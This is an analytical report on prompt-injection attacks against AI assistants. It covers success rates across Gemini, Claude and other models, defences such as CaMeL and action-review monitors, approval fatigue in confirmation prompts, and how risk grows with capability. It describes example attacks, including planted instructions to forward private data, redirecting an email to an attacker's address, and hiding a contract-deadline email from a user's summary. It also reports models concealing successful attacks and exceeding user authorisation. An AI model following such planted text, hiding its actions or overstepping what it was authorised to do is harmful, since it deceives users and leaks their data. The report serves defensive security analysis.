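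On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18% with Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without adaptive tests, they would have overestimated the new model's resistance.

Adversarial training was more useful when combined with another defence. Adding the warning to the trained model reduced TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning. The training also didn't noticeably harm the model's ordinary performance, a common worry about this method. But Shi and colleagues used the same attack methods for training and testing, so their tests don't measure how well the protection works against new methods.

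### Newer results and outside tests

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. *INFUSE* (2026), which has some of the latest published figures, tested hidden instructions on models from several developers. Attacks succeeded in 23.2% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20.2% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 41.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. A language model judged these outcomes, and a simpler automatic check gave lower rates of 18.5%, 16.0% and 36.2%. The result for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the least certain because it comes from only 94 runs, which didn't cover every attack. These rates aren't comparable with Shi and colleagues' because the attacks and tasks were different.

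*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and its visible reply met the scenario's conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user. This definition is strict, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time.

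These tests used models that lacked some of the protections in Google's consumer app, so they may overstate the risk to its users. Nassi and colleagues, SafeBreach and Miggo attacked Google's products and got past whatever safeguards were in place. Their results show that those safeguards could fail, but not how often. No outside team appears to have published a test of the November 2026 layers, and Nassi and colleagues' lower risk ratings were only forecasts.

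### Choosing the actions before reading the content

Most of the defences above let the model read untrusted content and then choose what to do next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that keeps untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. CaMeL uses two models, an idea from Willison. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but it never sees emails or web pages. The quarantined model reads those but can't call tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores whatever the quarantined model extracts.

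Suppose a user asks the assistant to add up last year's electricity bills and email the total to their accountant. The plan might be:

1. Search the mailbox for the bills.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the amount from each one.
3. Add the amounts.
4. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
5. Email the total to that address.

If a bill contains hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages, the quarantined model may try to follow them, but it has no tool for forwarding messages, and the plan contains no such step. At most, it can report a false amount, which would make the total wrong.

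A fixed plan doesn't fully protect the details used in each step. If the accountant's address wasn't in the contacts, the plan might have the quarantined model find it in an email, and an attacker's email could supply a different address. The assistant would then follow the plan but send the total to the attacker.

CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. The labels carry over to anything calculated from those values, so a total calculated from private bills stays private. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. A policy could block private data from being sent to an address taken from an untrusted email, even if the address looked genuine.

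These policies run at each step of the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, it could reject a plan that makes a payment without asking for approval.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the assistant takes, but it can't add a new one. For example, if a plan includes the step "if the bill is overdue, pay it", a forged bill could trigger the payment, but it couldn't make the assistant delete the user's files.

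Planted text can still make a summary false despite the guarantee, so CaMeL mainly reduces usage risk. It also relies on the user's request being trustworthy, which it isn't if the user has unknowingly pasted in an attacker's text. The privileged model can also misinterpret an honest request and write a bad plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained hidden instructions. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore also emailed the applicants' information to an outside address, even though every agent used CaMeL.

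An extended version of CaMeL passes untrusted data between agents separately from the instructions. In tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the extended version. The tests covered only CaMeL's fixed plans, with no policies on data.

The evidence on how many tasks CaMeL can still complete is mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant tasks, with "comparable task performance". In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), 1.3% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack.

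The completion rate may be low because tasks in the newer test often require the assistant to work out details from what it reads. The attacks changed those details instead of adding an unrelated action. Progent, a defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make, reduced attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the altered action used a tool that the task needed anyway.

Other defences were less secure but kept the assistant useful. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted content reduced the attack success rate to 10.4%, and the assistant still completed 98.5% of ordinary tasks. With the isolation part of a system called DRIFT, 6.6% of attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 98.0% of ordinary tasks.

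CaMeL's drawbacks may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version reduced task completion less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest ones. Some requests will remain difficult for any design that fixes the plan in advance. If a user says "do the tasks in my email", the assistant can't plan the steps until it has read the email. Google's November account doesn't mention CaMeL.

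### Whether people read confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt can let the user stop an unwanted action when the assistant has misread a request or followed an outsider's instructions, but only if the user reads it. If prompts appear often and the actions are nearly always harmless, people may start approving them automatically, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

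The best available evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt during a programming session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repeated prompts may have reduced testers' attention, although tiredness could also have contributed.

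The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were in a study, so they may have cared less about the consequences. A programmer's command can also be harder to understand than "Send $389 to this company?" The 13.6% figure therefore can't be applied directly to Gemini. Anthropic ran the study to support a change that replaces many of these prompts in its own product with an automatic check.

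Anthropic's check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the material the assistant has read. This keeps an attacker's text and the assistant's own persuasive excuses away from the check. Shi and colleagues' user-instruction classifier used the same principle. The disadvantage is that the check can't always determine whether a detail, such as an account number, came from a reliable source.

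The check did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, missing 17% of 52 such actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

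Anthropic also commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the check. But the attacks were a fixed set developed against an older Claude model. Without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the check could lower it very little.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to make a meaningful decision. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but a plan also shows the purpose of the work, which is hard to see from one command. For the electricity bill, Gemini could search the old statements without asking, then show the household the current and proposed rate plans side by side, with prices, and ask for approval only once, before switching.

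Some confirmation prompts are worth keeping even if users usually approve them. Help Net Security reports that Google's new connections for outside agents require confirmation for bulk edits, where one mistaken approval could affect many files. Google also plans approvals that expire after a set time. These would limit the damage from a permission the user granted by mistake or has forgotten, but the user would have to be asked again.

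## How the risks change as capabilities expand

Gavish writes that more sophisticated models, more automation and a wider range of content give attackers a constantly changing field to work in. The argument that risk grows with capability has five premises:

1. More sources of text give attackers more ways in.
2. More stored data means there is more to lose.
3. More tools mean more ways to do harm.
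4. Longer work without supervision leaves fewer chances to notice a problem.
5. Resistance to attack does not improve enough to compensate.

For attacks, a simple formula connects the five:

`expected loss per year = a × p × L`

Here *a* is the number of attacks the assistant reads in a year, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *L* is the average loss when one does. Extra sources raise *a*. Extra data and tools raise *L*, as does a lack of supervision, because the harm continues until someone notices it. If *a* and *L* both tripled, *p* would have to fall to a ninth of its old value to keep the expected loss the same. If *p* fell further than that, the risk could fall even though the first four premises were all true.

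The formula leaves out accidents, which depend on how reliably the assistant works. An assistant that halves its error rate per action but takes ten times as many actions will make five times as many errors.

### Counting the paths

Willison's three conditions for data theft are a source of untrusted text, a store of private data and an outgoing action. Each combination of the three gives an attacker a possible path, so the number of possible paths is the number of sources times the number of stores times the number of outgoing actions.

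Suppose a simple assistant has two sources (email and web pages), two stores (mailbox and calendar) and one outgoing action (sending email), which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths. A more capable assistant has six sources (email, invitations, shared files, web pages, notifications and chats shared by other people), five stores (mailbox, calendar, files, photos and memory) and four outgoing actions (sending email, creating events, opening web addresses and posting on websites), which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 paths. It has three times as many components as the simple assistant, but 30 times as many paths. One more source would add 2 paths to the simple assistant and 20 to the capable one.

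The 120 paths differ greatly in importance, and one may account for most of the risk, so having 30 times as many paths doesn't make the capable assistant 30 times as dangerous. Any stranger can send an email, and a mailbox may contain password-reset messages. A path from a shared chat through the photo library to a calendar event that only colleagues can see is far less useful to most attackers. A developer can also block some combinations, as Google tried to do by stopping Gemini's calendar component from starting the one that controls the home.

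The count also leaves out attacks that need no private data, such as deleting a file. The count is most useful for deciding what to remove. Removing one of the four outgoing actions closes 30 paths for theft, and removing all four closes them all.

### More sources

A new data source gives an attacker a way in only if the attacker can write to it. It adds less risk if the assistant already reads email from strangers, unless email is much better defended than the new source.

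However, some kinds of access are much easier to attack than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. None of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts worked when the model used a graphical interface without safeguards. Adding computer control to an assistant may therefore raise the average *p* as well as *a*.

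Across all 13 models in the competition, however, attacks succeeded more often with ordinary tools (4.8%) than with computer control (3.1%) or in coding (2.5%). The scenarios differed between settings, which may explain some of the gap.

### More data and more tools

The potential loss grows with the amount of stored data, but not in proportion. If the password-reset emails in a mailbox already let a thief into the user's other accounts, another ten years of newsletters adds almost nothing to the loss. A new kind of data can add much more. For example, the mailbox may show where a family lives, and a calendar may show when they will be away. No published study appears to measure how the loss from an attack changes with the amount of data, so the evidence for this relationship is mostly individual cases.

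The case that tools increase risk is stronger. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send email, run commands or process payments as a high-impact target. Tools can also be more dangerous together than separately. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

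An assistant's potential for harm is better measured by the most harmful thing it can do with all its permissions combined than by the number of tools it has. For example, if the electricity company offered a connection that could only read past usage, and the household used it instead of signing in through the browser, Gemini would gain a tool but lose the ability to change the household's rate plan.

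### Longer work without supervision

*INFUSE* tested 19 models on long tasks and found that attacks succeeded more often against models that normally took more steps, with a correlation of about 0.50. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near 0 to almost 0.8. Within each model, task length was unrelated to attack success. This suggests that length alone doesn't make an attack more likely to work, and that models that take more steps differ in some other way.

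An attack can also succeed without the user noticing. In one scenario from the 2026 competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user gets a normal-looking summary and may miss the deadline.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those cases, its reply also met the competition's conditions, such as hiding the attack, compared with about 24% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action. A user who reads only the final reply could therefore miss many successful attacks, though these attackers were trying to hide them.

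These results support the premise for users who check only at the end. Users who approve every step may not do much better, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command. Removing supervision does the most harm when users lose a few meaningful checks, such as approving a new rate plan, and the least when they lose dozens of prompts that nobody reads.

### A small chance, many times

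Even a very low success rate can add up. If each attack has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 100 attacks give a 63% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, 1,000 attacks give the same chance. A model that is ten times as resistant therefore offers no extra protection to someone whose assistant reads ten times as many attacks.

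Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares measured results for three Claude models with the results we would expect if attempts were independent, calculated from the success rate of one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

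| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than predicted, probably because some tasks are easy to attack and others are very hard. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. One attempt on a random task would then succeed 1% of the time, and so would 100 attempts on the same task.

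An attacker who learns from failed tries can improve the odds of later ones. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model, in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, some of this difference could be due to chance.

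Attacks on different people are also related, because millions of users share the same model. Participants in the 2026 competition found one template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If an attack like this reached many users, it might fail on nearly all or succeed on a large share. The average number of victims would still be *np*, or 1 in both calculations above, but the losses would come in bursts. A developer could go months without an incident and wrongly conclude that its users were safe.

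### Whether newer models resist better

The best evidence on resistance to attacks comes from public red-teaming competitions, in which people are paid to find weaknesses, and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Figures from these sources are hard to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which just over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4%. In the 2026 competition the rate was 3.2%. The second competition used different models, counted only indirect attacks and usually required the attacker to hide what had happened, so the similar rates don't show that models made no progress.

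Comparing models on the same test is more informative. Anthropic tested four of its models in a browser, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models from several developers on producing compliance documents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the 2026 competition. The table also includes attacks that succeeded in that competition and that the organisers later repeated on other models.

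| Test | Older model | Newer model | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Sonnet 4, 13.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% | Adaptive, with 100 attempts per environment |
| Attacks from the 2026 competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 16% | Fixed, and already successful against some model |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.5% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | Up to 15 attempts |
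| Compliance documents | GPT-4o, 55.8% | Claude Sonnet 5, 10.7% | Several types of planted instruction |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 97% | Gemini 4 Argon, 13% | Adaptive, with up to 150 tries |

The newer model did better in every row, but not always because it was newer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 come from different developers, and Gemini 3.6 Flash belongs to a lighter line of models than Argon. In Anthropic's browser test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4.

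Safeguards outside the model can reduce successful attacks more than moving to a newer model does. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, while the rate against the newer Opus 4.5 without safeguards was 8.0%. Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards had a rate of 1.4%.

The gap between developers is also large. In the 2026 competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's tests of three GPT-5.6 models gave average rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for indirect attacks. These rates can't be ranked against Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 because the companies used different attacks and scenarios. They also aren't estimates of how often customers will suffer a breach.

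The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, this would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The attacks might also improve.

### Instruction-following and resistance

Training can make a model less likely to accept an attacker's instructions even as it gets better at carrying them out. The newer results can therefore be true alongside the finding by Shi and colleagues that better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack.

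The link between general ability and resistance to attack is weak. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the success rate of attacks was −0.31, not statistically significant. *INFUSE* found a correlation of −0.28 using a different test of knowledge. In both cases, more capable models were slightly harder to attack, but models with almost the same ability could differ greatly in resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

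A user therefore can't assume that a cleverer assistant is a safer one. How the developer trained the model seems to matter more.

### Stronger attackers

More capable models also help attackers. Kurakin and colleagues had AI models attack seven other models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

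| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

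Gemini 3.7 Flash looks fairly secure against the older attacker but not against the newer one. The results of a safety test can therefore become outdated even if the model never changes. Nearly every attack succeeded against the last three models, which anyone can download and run, even though they performed well on standard capability tests.

Using each Gemini model to attack itself helps show whether defence is keeping up with attack. Attacks succeeded within 150 tries in 83% of scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Resistance has therefore improved faster than attacks overall, though not at every step. People who keep using an older model don't benefit, because attackers can use the newest one.

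The rates in the table probably overstate the danger to Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model. They also chose mostly harmless goals, to test whether a model ignores planted instructions even when they don't look dangerous. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 tries. That is much lower than 83%, but the scenarios, the attacker and the number of tries were different.

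Old attacks have become much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks kept from the 2026 competition now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The organisers give developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models, so some of this improvement may come from training on similar examples.

The fifth premise is therefore doubtful as a general claim. Against attackers of the same generation, *p* fell by a factor of about six between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Argon. This would more than offset a doubling of both *a* and *L*, but not a tripling of both. Nobody appears to have measured how much either has grown for ordinary users. The premise is most convincing for a determined attacker who can test hundreds of versions of an attack before sending one.

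### How common attacks are outside tests

The largest count of indirect prompt injections so far covers the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

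An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would come across such a page about once every three and a half years. Across 100 million users, that would be about 80,000 encounters a day. Both figures are rough, because real browsing isn't random and the search could find only phrases similar to known ones. More than half of the instructions that site owners had added were in technical headers, which many assistants may never read.

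Few of these instructions resemble the attacks in research papers. Khodayari and colleagues also used two search services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to about 15,400 instructions. Of these, 95% came from 54 templates. The most common was an instruction for an AI system to return random numbers. About 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. Many site owners apparently wanted to keep automated visitors away rather than steal data.

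Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing embedded instructions. Most models ignored the instructions, but smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received only plain text. Keeping the page's structure reduced this to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials tested only summaries, so they don't show how often an assistant would carry out a harmful action.

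There appears to be no comparable count for private email or calendars. The security firms' findings described earlier show that attackers use email, but not what share of messages contain an attack. For a personal assistant, that share matters more than the figure for web pages, because an attacker can choose whom to email but has to wait for someone to visit a web page.

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that even successful injections often achieved little in the past because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out harmful actions. More capable assistants are more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI agents to reduce their costs. If Google is right, *a* will depend partly on *L*, since people will write more attacks when each success is worth more. The low number of attacks today is therefore weak evidence about the number in two years.

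### What happens to content risk

Content risk depends on more than the number of tools. For deliberately harmful requests, it depends mainly on how often the model refuses and how useful its answer is when it complies.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares several generations of models that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests or steered the user towards something safe.

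| Subject of the request | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash | Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling or secretly watching someone | 62.1% to 83.3% | 57.8% to 75.0% | 81.2% to 80.9% |
| Biological weapons | 57.0% to 65.7% | 24.4% to 59.9% | 52.4% to 63.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 66.9% to 73.6% | 48.0% to 63.5% | 61.6% to 75.3% |
| Non-sexual harm to children | 64.9% to 77.8% | 43.0% to 72.8% | 77.8% to 80.7% |

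Nearly all the rates improved. Reflection designed the test and reported the best overall result for its own model, Beam, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The scoring was also strict, because an answer counted as a failure even if it left out the dangerous details.

Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but it also failed to answer 18.5% of harmless ones. Giving it web search slightly reduced its refusals of harmful requests, so extra tools can affect content risk too.

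A model that fails less often can still cause as much harm if it is more capable, because it gives more useful help each time it fails. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. One successful jailbreak of Astra could therefore be more useful to a criminal than many of an older model. Anthropic reports a milder version of this problem in Claude Opus 5. The model gave fewer poor answers about elections than Opus 4.8, but some of its answers on reducing the harm from risky behaviour were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

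Attacks by outsiders can also cause content harm, which should decrease as models get better at resisting them. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Claude Sonnet 5 never followed planted instructions that openly tried to override its task, and it followed those that tried to extract data only 2% of the time. Its average across all kinds of planted text was 10.7%, so other kinds must have worked considerably more often. The attacks that still succeed may be the ones that look most like ordinary content, which are also hard for a reader to spot.

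As models improve, unintentional errors may become rarer, but users may also check for them less. Suppose a model misreads one hospital letter in 20, and patients catch nine out of ten errors because they have learned to check its summaries. Five patients in every thousand are left with a false summary. If a better model misreads only one letter in 100, but patients trust it and stop checking, the number rises to ten.
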